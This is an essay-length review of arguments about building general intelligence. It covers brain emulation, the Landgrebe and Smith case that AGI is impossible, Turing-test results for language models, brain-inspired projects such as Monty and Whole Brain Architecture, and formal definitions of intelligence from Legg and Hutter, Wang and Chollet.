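Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and biology offers no sign that the brain is an exception. The most serious objection is a strong form of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical but still acts on the brain. If this is true, a simulation of the brain's physical parts will leave out one of the causes of human behavior. Chalmers is himself a milder kind of dualist, who thinks that facts about consciousness go beyond the physical facts. But he finds little evidence of non-physical interference in the brain, and adds that people might be able to emulate or create such a process even if it existed. He doesn't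 regard the matter as entirely settled. For practical purposes, the premise that the brain is a machine is well supported, because nobody has found a neuron doing something that its chemistry and inputs could not explain.

The premise that people will be able to emulate the brain faces more objections. Chalmers supports it by claiming that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's physics is a way of emulating the machine. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that this works for the brain, because he thinks human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that Penrose still considers the brain a mechanical system, so engineers could build an artificial device that uses the same quantum processes. This reply preserves the conclusion, but the conclusion then applies to a new kind of hardware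 instead of a program on an ordinary computer. Pennachin and Goertzel see no convincing evidence for Penrose's idea, though they concede that mathematics alone cannot rule it out.

The cost of simulation seems to me a harder problem than Penrose's, but it needs no exotic physics.

Even if a computer could in principle simulate a brain's 10²⁶ atoms, nobody may ever have the scanner or the computer to do it. The emulation argument therefore depends on a coarser level of description, perhaps neurons, at which a simulation is feasible and still behaves like a person. Whether the brain has such a level is an empirical question. Chalmers relies on the steady growth of biological knowledge and on a time frame of centuries. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, and thought that most neuroscientists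 found Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation too optimistic.

An emulation would be an AI almost by definition. A simulation that included every neuron but produced only noise would not count as an emulation, because it would not reproduce human patterns of behaviour. This makes the premise safe but leaves all the difficulty in the one before it. Searle, with his Chinese room, and the philosopher Ned Block object that a system might behave exactly like a person and still lack understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside for the purposes of his argument by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A system that produced the outputs of a brilliant scientist would change the world whether or not it understood anything.

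Even if every premise is true, emulation alone leads to human-level intelligence and not much further. Beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, just as, in Chalmers's comparison, getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. People could go further by combining emulation with other methods, such as running emulations on faster hardware, running many together, altering them, or studying them to learn how thinking works.

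The existence of human intelligence also supports an alternative to copying the brain. In a separate argument for AI, Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument favours artificial evolution or machine learning at least as much as emulation. An opponent can answer that evolution may have needed an enormously complicated history or a lot of luck. Early attempts at artificial evolution give this objection some support. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs that Pennachin and Goertzel review, produced the equivalent of single-celled organisms and then settled into a stable state. A later version produced simple multicellular creatures but did not develop beyond them.

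### From the brain to its copy

An atom-for-atom duplicate of a brain would behave like the original because the same laws would act on the same parts. The argument for a less exact copy is by analogy. The copy resembles the brain in structure, so it should also have the brain's abilities. This argument is only as good as the resemblance in the features that produce those abilities, and nobody yet knows which features those are.

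Modeling the brain in less detail weakens the analogy. A project that models groups of neurons instead of single ones may still capture everything that matters, but the copy's similarity to the brain is no longer enough to show this. The project also needs independent evidence that the details inside each group make no difference.

A difference in material may also weaken it, depending on what kind of thing intelligence is. A clay violin would not sound like a violin even if its shape were exactly right, but an abacus gives the same sums with wooden or brass beads. Functionalists hold that the mind is like the abacus, and that what matters is how its parts affect one another, not what they are made of. Rapaport makes the related point that a simulation of something that processes information, unlike a simulation of a storm, can be the real thing. Simulated addition gives a real answer, for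 example, and he puts thinking in the same class.

Chalmers defends functionalism about consciousness with a thought experiment. Tiny devices enter a person's brain, and each attaches to a neuron, learns how that neuron responds to its inputs, and then replaces it. If every device does exactly what its neuron did, the person goes on talking and acting as before, until no biological neurons are left. If the final, artificial brain were not conscious, consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a small part of one, must have ended a complete inner life. If it faded, the person must at some stage have seen only in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both too implausible to accept and concludes that the artificial brain would be fully conscious.

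The thought experiment is simpler on the question of ability, because the person's behaviour never changes, but only because the replacements are assumed to be perfect. Chalmers grants that if no computation can reproduce what a neuron does, computer parts could not serve as the replacements. A critic could add that real neurons release chemicals, use energy, grow and rewire themselves, and that perhaps only something very like a living cell could do all of this at once. Functionalists can accept this objection, since it concerns what neurons do rather than what they are made of, but if it is right, running a brain as software might not be possible.

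Advocates of emulation often say that intelligence will emerge once enough of the brain is in place. "Emerge" can mean two different things. In weak emergence, a whole has a property that none of its parts has, but someone who knew everything about the parts and their arrangement could infer it. A traffic jam is weakly emergent because it follows from how the drivers brake and accelerate, even if nobody predicted it. In strong emergence, even that knowledge would not be enough to infer the property. Consciousness is the standard example, though some philosophers think strong emergence makes no sense.

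If intelligence is weakly emergent, a simulation that gets the brain's parts and their interactions right will produce it, just as a good simulation of drivers produces traffic jams. Strong emergence raises a difficulty only under certain assumptions. If a strongly emergent property changes what neurons do, then neurons in a whole brain do not simply follow the laws that scientists find by studying them separately, and a simulation that uses only those laws will go wrong. If the property has no effect on behaviour, the copy will do everything the brain does, with or without it. The property may also appear wherever the right organisation does, in which case an artificial brain would have it too. Chalmers holds a view of this sort about consciousness, so a person can believe that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts and still expect a good copy to be conscious.

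A copy of the brain may not work if it is missing parts that its overall behavior depends on, just as a traffic simulation produces no jams if its drivers never brake. Talk of emergence can tempt people to overlook this and assume that a copy with known gaps will work anyway.

### The argument that only narrow AI is possible

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain is the only possible model for general intelligence and conclude that general intelligence in a machine is impossible. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. As Rapaport reconstructs the full argument, it runs as follows:

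1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can do this for a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and only narrow AI remains.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system's behaviour depends on a long stretch of its past, not just the last step or two, and averages over time or over many cases lose information about it. Averages are enough to describe a coin, because a thousand tosses of one coin come out much like one toss each of a thousand coins. But a person changes with experience, so no average over other people or over her earlier years captures what she will do next.

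Rapaport objects first to the word "impossible". Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no general solution. One example is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this proof as an example of impossibility, but they give no proof of the same kind for complex systems. They show at most that known methods fail. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but dismiss the prospect of a big enough breakthrough, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

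Rapaport also denies that AGI requires emulation. He distinguishes between simulating an ability, or producing the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulating it, or doing so by the same procedure. Two programs, for example, can both sort a list correctly by different methods. In his view, most AI researchers want only the ability. Human ability covers a range, and a machine has to fall somewhere within it but doesn't have to reproduce any particular person. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

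A model also does not have to be complete to be useful. Every model leaves things out, and people get by with a very partial picture of the world. They drive cars, calm children and interpret jokes, sometimes wrongly, without an adequate theory of traffic, children or humour. If people can cope with a complex world this way, Rapaport sees no reason why a machine could not do so just as imperfectly. Engineers similarly build steam engines and other devices whose turbulence nobody can calculate exactly.

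Defenders of the impossibility argument can reply that nobody has an adequate model of intelligence at any level of exactness, and that they never asked for a perfect one. Scientists cannot even explain how a parrot handles a new situation on its first attempt. This is a fair description of what people don't know, but it doesn't follow that they will never know it.

The atmosphere is a complex system, so it is a good test of the claim about such systems. Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts storms several days ahead better than earlier methods, though nobody fully understands how. So a model of a complex system can be useful well before it is complete. Forecasts get worse with time because small errors grow, and for the same reason a brain emulation would eventually have different thoughts from the original person. But it would not have to predict that person's thoughts to be intelligent.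 A climate model cannot give the date of a storm fifty years from now, yet it can produce storms of the right kind about as often as they really occur. Similarly, an emulation would need to reproduce the kind of thinking a brain does rather than one person's exact thoughts, and the argument from complexity does little to show that it couldn't.

### A test case: open conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an earlier version of the argument. They held that AGI requires the ability to hold a conversation on any subject, and that no machine could ever do this. They started from human conversation for two reasons. First, broad definitions of intelligence include too much. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, then a roundworm with 302 neurons is intelligent because it can reproduce in a compost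 heap. Second, almost any job for a general machine, from moving furniture to handling insurance claims, would require it to understand what people say or write. Pennachin and Goertzel disagree that conversation is necessary. They say that a machine that could pass for a person would be intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail to pass, just as people would fail to pass for pocket calculators.

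In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith named three obstacles that they considered insurmountable. First, conversations do not meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model, partly because a remark can depend on something said much earlier, as when two people discover that they misunderstood each other at the start. Second, conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no training set could be large enough. Third, much of what speakers mean is implicit, so recordings of their words leave out the interpretations that a machine would have to learn. They thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to increase a score, could not help either, because conversation has no equivalent of winning at Go. They expected most people to notice quickly that they were talking to a machine.

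The performance of systems at the time was consistent with this view. Landgrebe and Smith describe chatbots that gave bland answers such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test, where a typical question was which US state is the largest by land mass.

Later models did far better. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Jones and Bergen (2025), describes a randomised test in the form Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time. When Jones and Bergen instructed the model GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona,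 interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of games, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

The result depends on the setting. In another test by the same researchers, their best version of an earlier model, GPT-4, passed as human 49.7% of the time, while real people passed 66% of the time. *Who are you?* also describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players talking to a model recognised it 60% of the time, only somewhat better than guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the test in Finnish, but notes that some other versions of the test have given different results. The Finnish case is informative because models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and because earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew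 up in Finland, had trouble passing as majority Finns.

The forecast that most people would quickly notice they were talking to a machine was therefore wrong, at least for short text conversations. The technical reasons behind it have not held up well either. A language model predicts its next word from the conversation so far, within a large limit, rather than from the last remark alone, so it can return to an early misunderstanding. Developers also found a way to score replies. They collect people's judgements about which of two replies is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Although nobody writes down how speakers interpret one another, models can evidently learn enough from the words themselves to give suitable replies.

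The worry about training data was better founded. A test score guarantees performance only on new cases from the same source, and human conversation as a whole has no fixed source to sample fairly. No theorem therefore guarantees that a language model will handle the next conversation well. But Landgrebe and Smith wrongly treated the lack of a guarantee as proof of failure.

They could still say that a short chat falls far short of mastering conversation "in its full generality", as they put it in 2019, and they never accepted Turing's own version of the test as a criterion for AGI. A few minutes of text cannot show how a machine would manage a ten-year friendship or a quarrel in a crowded room. But they also gave a more practical standard, that a machine should be able to discuss an open-ended range of topics without people having to make special efforts because it is a machine. Current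 language models largely meet that standard in writing. If only unlimited mastery counts, it is hard to say what observation could count against the claim, and people do not have unlimited mastery either.

Defenders of the 2019 argument may reply that language models only compute likely sequences of words and understand nothing. That repeats Searle's objection, whereas Landgrebe and Smith had said they were asking what machines could do, not whether they were conscious. Although Rapaport criticized Landgrebe and Smith, in 2023 he shared some of their doubts about language models. He thought the models only appeared to reason and remember, and that statistical learning would need to be supplemented by systems with explicit knowledge and rules.

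Language models learned to converse from text and people's ratings, without anyone copying a brain. At least in conversation, this counts against the premise that only an emulation could reach human-level ability. Landgrebe and Smith share that premise with the most committed advocates of copying the brain.

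## Copying how the brain is organised instead of its cells

Even if a machine can learn to converse without copying the brain, the brain may still be the best guide to the rest of general intelligence. Some researchers think general intelligence comes from a few principles of how the brain is organised, which engineers could implement on a computer without imitating neurons.

Copying the brain's organisation has worked before. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex detect edges and pass signals to cells that respond to more complex patterns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI*, trace convolutional networks, widely used for images, back to that work. The designers kept the layered arrangement, left out nearly everything else about the cells, and let training set the weights. Researchers in two programmes hope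 to do something similar for intelligence as a whole. The Thousand Brains Project copies one small circuit many times, while the Whole Brain Architecture approach copies the division of labour between the brain's parts.

### Thousand Brains: one circuit, repeated

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. A column is 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres across, and all its neurons respond to the same small patch of skin, retina or other sensory surface. If Mountcastle was right, much the same circuit underlies sight, touch and language, and engineers who understood one column would understand a large part of human intelligence.

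The entrepreneur and brain theorist Jeff Hawkins has developed a theory of what a column does. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, propose that every column learns complete objects, even in the first regions of the cortex to process visual input. In the usual account, those regions detect simple features and only later regions recognise whole objects. Hawkins and his colleagues accept that ample evidence supports the usual account, but they point to connections it doesn't explain. For example, later regions also get input from the senses that bypasses the earlier ones, and as far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement.

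A column receives input from only a tiny patch of an object at a time. In the theory, it therefore learns the object much as a person would by running one fingertip over it, recording the input at each position. The positions are measured in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object rather than to the room. Many columns each learn their own model of the same object, hence the name "Thousand Brains".

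The project's software, Monty, replaces the column with a program called a learning module. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. During training, a simulated camera or finger moves over an object. At each stop, the module stores the position on the object, the direction and curvature of the surface there, and features such as colour. It therefore represents each object as a cloud of labelled points.

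To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one consists of a known object, a possible rotation R of that object, a possible sensor position x on it, and a running score. When the sensor moves by d in the room, the module changes the position in each hypothesis to x + R⁻¹d. Applying R⁻¹ undoes the supposed rotation and so converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. The module then compares what the sensor finds with the points it has stored near the new position.

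Suppose the sensor starts at the front of a mug and moves five centimetres to the right. If the handle is on the right, the sensor should now be on the handle. If somebody has turned the mug halfway round, the sensor should be on the smooth side. A thin, tightly curved surface would raise the score of the first hypothesis and lower that of the second. A mismatch in colour never lowers a score, so Monty relies mostly on shape. The module stops once one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

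A system with several modules can reach an answer sooner by voting. If two fingers are touching the mug, the first finger's module works out, for each of its leading hypotheses, where on the mug the second finger would be if that hypothesis were true. It sends the results to the second finger's module, which raises the score of any of its own hypotheses that put its finger in about the same place. The modules therefore have to agree on where the mug is and which way it faces, as well as that it is a mug. In Leadholm and colleagues' experiments, Monty needed fewer movements when it had more modules, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

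### How well Monty works

Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, showing it each one in 14 rotations, and then tested it in stages of increasing difficulty.

| Test condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Rotations seen in training, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
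| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors, every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty's training included none of these disturbances, so they test how well it handles distribution shift. Its performance drops only modestly until the objects lose their colours. Many of the objects would be hard for people to tell apart by shape alone.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, which are image-processing neural networks with the same design as most language models. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, and a transformer trained from scratch about 30%. Guessing would give 1.3%. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty did, but was much worse at judging their rotation. The difference was greatest when the systems learned the objects one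 after another. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly over the 77 objects, while the transformer lost the ability to recognise earlier objects as it learned new ones.

Monty's good memory follows from its design. It stores each object separately, so learning a new object cannot overwrite an old one. Separate storage also means that recognition takes more computation with every object Monty knows. Leadholm and colleagues respond that an earlier model with reference frames and a fixed amount of memory also resisted forgetting, and that Monty ends up with about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million. The comparison also favours Monty because its designers built in three-dimensional space and rotation, while the transformer had to learn both from a small set of pictures.

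An outside researcher, Goria (2026), has since run Monty in a different simulator. In *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, Monty got 220 of 231 trials right (95%) with familiar rotations, and about 201 of 231 (87%) with random rotations and noise. The first result is somewhat lower than the project's own, and the second is about the same.

Goria then gave Monty a problem that it could not solve by touch or sight. Four boxes looked identical, but each had a weight hidden in a different place, so they tumbled differently when thrown. Unaltered Monty could only guess, and was right 25% of the time. Goria wrote a program that predicts how each box should fly, and connected it to Monty in two ways. As a separate program that read Monty's list of hypotheses once, it raised the score to 68% after three throws. Built into the learning module, so that each throw changed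 the scores of the hypotheses directly, it reached 79%. When the separate program read the list again after every throw, it reached 84%, which is not significantly different from 79%, so these results do not show that copying the brain's organisation helped. The system needed the information from each throw to reach the hypotheses in time, and both layouts could provide it.

Monty is still a narrow system. Leadholm and colleagues tested it only on single objects in a simulator, and people supplied each object's name and rotation during training. The test used the same 77 objects Monty had learned, which is easier than recognising, for example, a mug of a different make. They had not yet dealt with objects that move, or with actions that change the world. The project has since gone further in some directions. *The Legend of Monty* (vclay, 2025), a video history, covers objects made up of other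 objects, a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound. The theory makes a much broader claim, that people use reference frames for everything they know, including mathematics and ideas about society, and none of these experiments bears on it.

### Whole Brain Architecture: a module for every part

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, an organisation in Tokyo, has promoted a different plan since 2015. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) argues that engineers could combine learning programs into one system in too many ways to search through them all, and proposes to look only at designs close to the brain's. The plan assumes that the brain's abilities can be divided among parts with well-defined functions, and that a learning program can take over each function.

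Neuroscientists first use published findings to draw a wiring diagram of which groups of neurons send signals to which others. The smallest unit in the diagram is a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. Yamakawa argues that a coarser diagram, with whole organs such as the hippocampus as its units, would leave out too much to recreate what the brain does, and that modelling the inside of each neuron would make the design too complicated and require too much computing power. Most of the data on the neocortex comes from humans, but much of the data on other regions comes from rodents and other primates.

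The second step is to say what each part computes. Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. Their wiring matches a known method of reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates how good each action is and corrects its estimates when the outcome is better or worse than expected. In the resulting diagram, one group of neurons calculates the value of actions, and another sends the correction as dopamine.

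Programmers can then write software to match the diagram without knowing much neuroscience. Several learning programs joined together are hard to control, so the programmers begin with simple hand-written rules for every part and replace these with learning modules one at a time. Different teams may build systems for different tasks. When two systems have a module for the same part of the brain, engineers merge the modules into one that serves both tasks. Yamakawa relies on this merging to produce generality, since an AGI has to apply what it learns from one task to another.

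The approach is weakest at deciding what each part computes. Yamakawa concedes that neuroscientists know the operating principles of only a few regions. The initiative tries to fill this gap with a procedure called Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition. Researchers choose a region and the overall job they think it does, and check that some set of software components could do that job. They then list as many ways as they can to divide the job among the region's groups of neurons, following the known connections. Finally, they discard any that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology or evolution.

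This method can cover almost the whole brain, because anatomists have mapped the wiring of many regions whose functions nobody has worked out. But several versions may remain after the last stage, and the initiative allows contradictory ones into its database as long as each is consistent with the evidence. Anatomy can also only help engineers choose between solutions they already know how to build. If a region works by a principle nobody has thought of, the candidates won't include the right version.

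By 2021 the initiative had a prototype database and diagrams for a few functions, and had begun work on others, including eye movements. Yamakawa set out four milestones, none of which was complete: a wiring diagram of nearly the whole brain, a matching diagram of functions, software that covers both, and a search for AGI among variants of that software. Yamakawa reports no test scores to compare with Monty's or a language model's, so the case for this approach depends on the argument that it narrows the search.

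### Grid cells as a test case

The Thousand Brains theory and the Whole Brain Architecture approach both draw on grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in rats in 2005. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells seem to help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Hawkins and colleagues propose that columns contain similar cells that track a sensor's position on an object. The initiative first applied its method to working out which part of the grid cells' region does path integration.

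If brain-like parts appear without anyone designing them, that would suggest they are a good solution and worth copying. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, seemed to have found an example. They trained a network to do path integration in a simulated room, and about a quarter of the units in one of its layers developed firing patterns like those of grid cells. When they built the network into a program that learned to navigate to goals, the program did better than versions without it and could take shortcuts.

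Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration with many different settings. Most learned to track position well, but few developed grid patterns. The patterns depended on particular choices about what the network had to output. In such experiments, networks are often trained to output the activity of simulated place cells, another kind of navigation cell, rather than coordinates. Details such as the shape and width of the areas in which those cells fire affected whether grid patterns appeared. In a reply, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) argued that their earlier theory had predicted which settings would produce grids, so the result was less fragile than it looked.

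Banino and colleagues' result supports the claim that ordinary training can produce brain-like patterns, and that a navigating program can make good use of them. It is much weaker evidence that any good navigator will develop grid cells, because the experimenters had already put some facts about the brain into the training targets. Schaeffer and colleagues' networks show that a system can do path integration without grid cells, though grid cells could still be useful to animals, which have to work with noisy neurons and limited energy. If Sorscher and colleagues are right, experimenters can use their theory to predict when grids will appear, but an engineer who only needs a machine to track its position can still choose other settings.

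In the theory behind Monty, for example, cells like grid cells have an important job. Monty works without them, storing positions as three ordinary coordinates, but it keeps the principle that a module should track where its sensor is on the object.

### Choosing what to copy

Engineers could easily substitute coordinates for the cells because they already knew what the cells were supposed to do. They don't know what most other features of the brain do, so they have to guess which ones matter. Researchers also disagree about which past successes came from the brain. Zhao and colleagues say that backpropagation, the method that uses calculus to adjust a network's weights, was inspired by the way brains strengthen and weaken synapses. Leadholm and colleagues say that attempts to find backpropagation in the brain conflict with several facts of biology, and they designed Monty to learn without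 it. Nearly all of the best-known AI systems of the past decade depend on backpropagation, so the number of successes credited to brain-inspired AI depends heavily on who is right.

Some engineers have guessed that the important feature of the brain is how its neurons signal. A spiking neural network is made of simplified neurons that send a brief pulse when their accumulated input reaches a threshold and stay silent otherwise. Neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, run these networks on many small processors working in parallel. Zhao and colleagues list uses in image and speech recognition, robotics and self-driving vehicles. The main attraction is low energy use, since a silent unit needs little power. Training is the main difficulty, because a pulse either happens or doesn't, so the calculus behind ordinary training doesn't apply directly and engineers have to approximate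 it. Spiking networks remain a specialised technology and have not so far produced broader abilities. The leading language models are still ordinary networks running on conventional AI chips.

Yamakawa would put off the choice by having engineers follow the anatomy of the whole brain as closely as they can, and more closely as neuroscience advances. Something may still be missing when all the parts work together, but Yamakawa expects it to be clear by then what it is. That seems optimistic to me, because if a system of many modules fails to show general intelligence, the fault could lie in any module, in the connections, or in some detail too fine for the diagram to show. Yamakawa does suggest one useful check, which is to disable a module and see whether the system fails in the same way as people with an injury to that part of the brain. This could reveal a module with the wrong function,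 but it would be less help in finding something that the whole design lacks.

Hawkins and colleagues choose to copy how the column works because, in their view, mammals became intelligent by adding more columns. This is a bolder guess, and Yamakawa's plan implies that it leaves out a great deal, including the basal ganglia and the hippocampus. It is also easier to test. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe their system as suited to learning a wide range of tasks quickly. If they are right about the column, the learning module that recognises mugs should also be able to learn how a machine behaves or what a sentence means, with new sensors and more copies but no redesign. Each new domain that required engineers to redesign the module would count against the theory.

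## Defining general intelligence without the brain

The Thousand Brains Project and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative both have to guess which features of the brain matter. Other researchers would first define general intelligence in terms that apply equally to people, animals and machines, and then design a system that fits the definition. On this view, the human brain is one example of general intelligence, and designers can ignore any feature of it without a clear purpose. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that an account of what humans do is of little use to a designer without a reason why every intelligent system should do the same.

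Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes a person or a computer by what it perceives, the internal states it passes through, and what it does. People who want to copy the brain want a computer to resemble a human in all three. Turing's test compares only what goes in and what comes out. A looser standard requires only that the computer get from its experience to its actions by the same general principles as a person. Such a machine might have very different experiences from a human's and so behave very differently. Wang prefers this standard because the closer kinds of resemblance make human biology and culture part of the meaning of intelligence.

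### Performance in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compared psychologists' definitions and took their common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best plan is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. An intelligent player also keeps count of the results, in case the coins are biased and another guess would do better. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, test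 or problem fits this format.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them.
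- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

Environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them, which rules out a plain average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is best. IQ tests reward the same preference for simplicity. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

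An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. If chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of its past observations, actions and rewards. This program takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

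A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so.

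Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. To be sure of finding the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to run all the shorter ones and check their output. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which (this is the halting problem). Even if the values of K were known, the search through possible futures would take far too long. With four possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking twenty steps ahead in a single environment means considering about 10³² futures.

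The score Υ is incomputable for the same reason, so it is a definition and not a test. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs as environments and testing agents in a large sample of them. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical test along these lines in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

The weights are the most questionable part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Program length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter concede that nobody has found an elegant solution to this problem, but they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

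### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", where resources are mainly computing power, memory and time. An intelligent system has to deal with problems that arrive at any moment, including ones it doesn't know how to solve, and it has to answer before it has considered everything relevant. It does this by relying on its past experience, which it keeps revising.

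Most software does not work under these conditions. A sorting program has a complete procedure and takes the same steps every time it gets the same list. A person who meets the same problem twice may solve it differently the second time because of what has happened in between. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats this dependence on experience as the main difference between a mind and an ordinary computer program.

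Wang judges definitions by four standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had applied to probability. A good definition stays close to ordinary usage, draws a clear boundary, leads to useful research, and is simple. Wang's own definition fits ordinary usage in one respect. People want some sign of flexibility before they call something intelligent, so they don't usually use the word for solving a problem by trying every possibility, even when that works perfectly.

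People also call an animal or an expert intelligent for succeeding at difficult things, and Wang's definition does less well here because it includes little about success. A system could adapt constantly and remain bad at everything. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of the definition but proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger part. Wang regards intelligence as a matter of degree, but unlike Legg and Hutter, he offers no formula for measuring it.

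### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in their own knowledge of the task, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough data this program could master any video game, although it can hardly generalise.

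One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players in a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Without the weights that he gives to different tasks and training histories, his measure is the average over those tasks of

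skill × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches. Difficulty is how much the test situations differ from anything the system or its developers prepared for. Prior knowledge is the useful information the system starts with, and experience is the information it gets in training. Suppose two programs start with no useful knowledge and reach the same level in the same new game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand. By this measure, the faster learner is a thousand times as intelligent, at least for that game.

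Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of a single scale for all possible minds. He thinks a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the tasks people can do are the only sensible range at present. He also thinks a fair comparison with humans must allow for what they know from birth. He takes four kinds of innate knowledge from developmental psychology: knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space. His test, ARC-AGI, assumes these four and nothing that people learn later, such as language.

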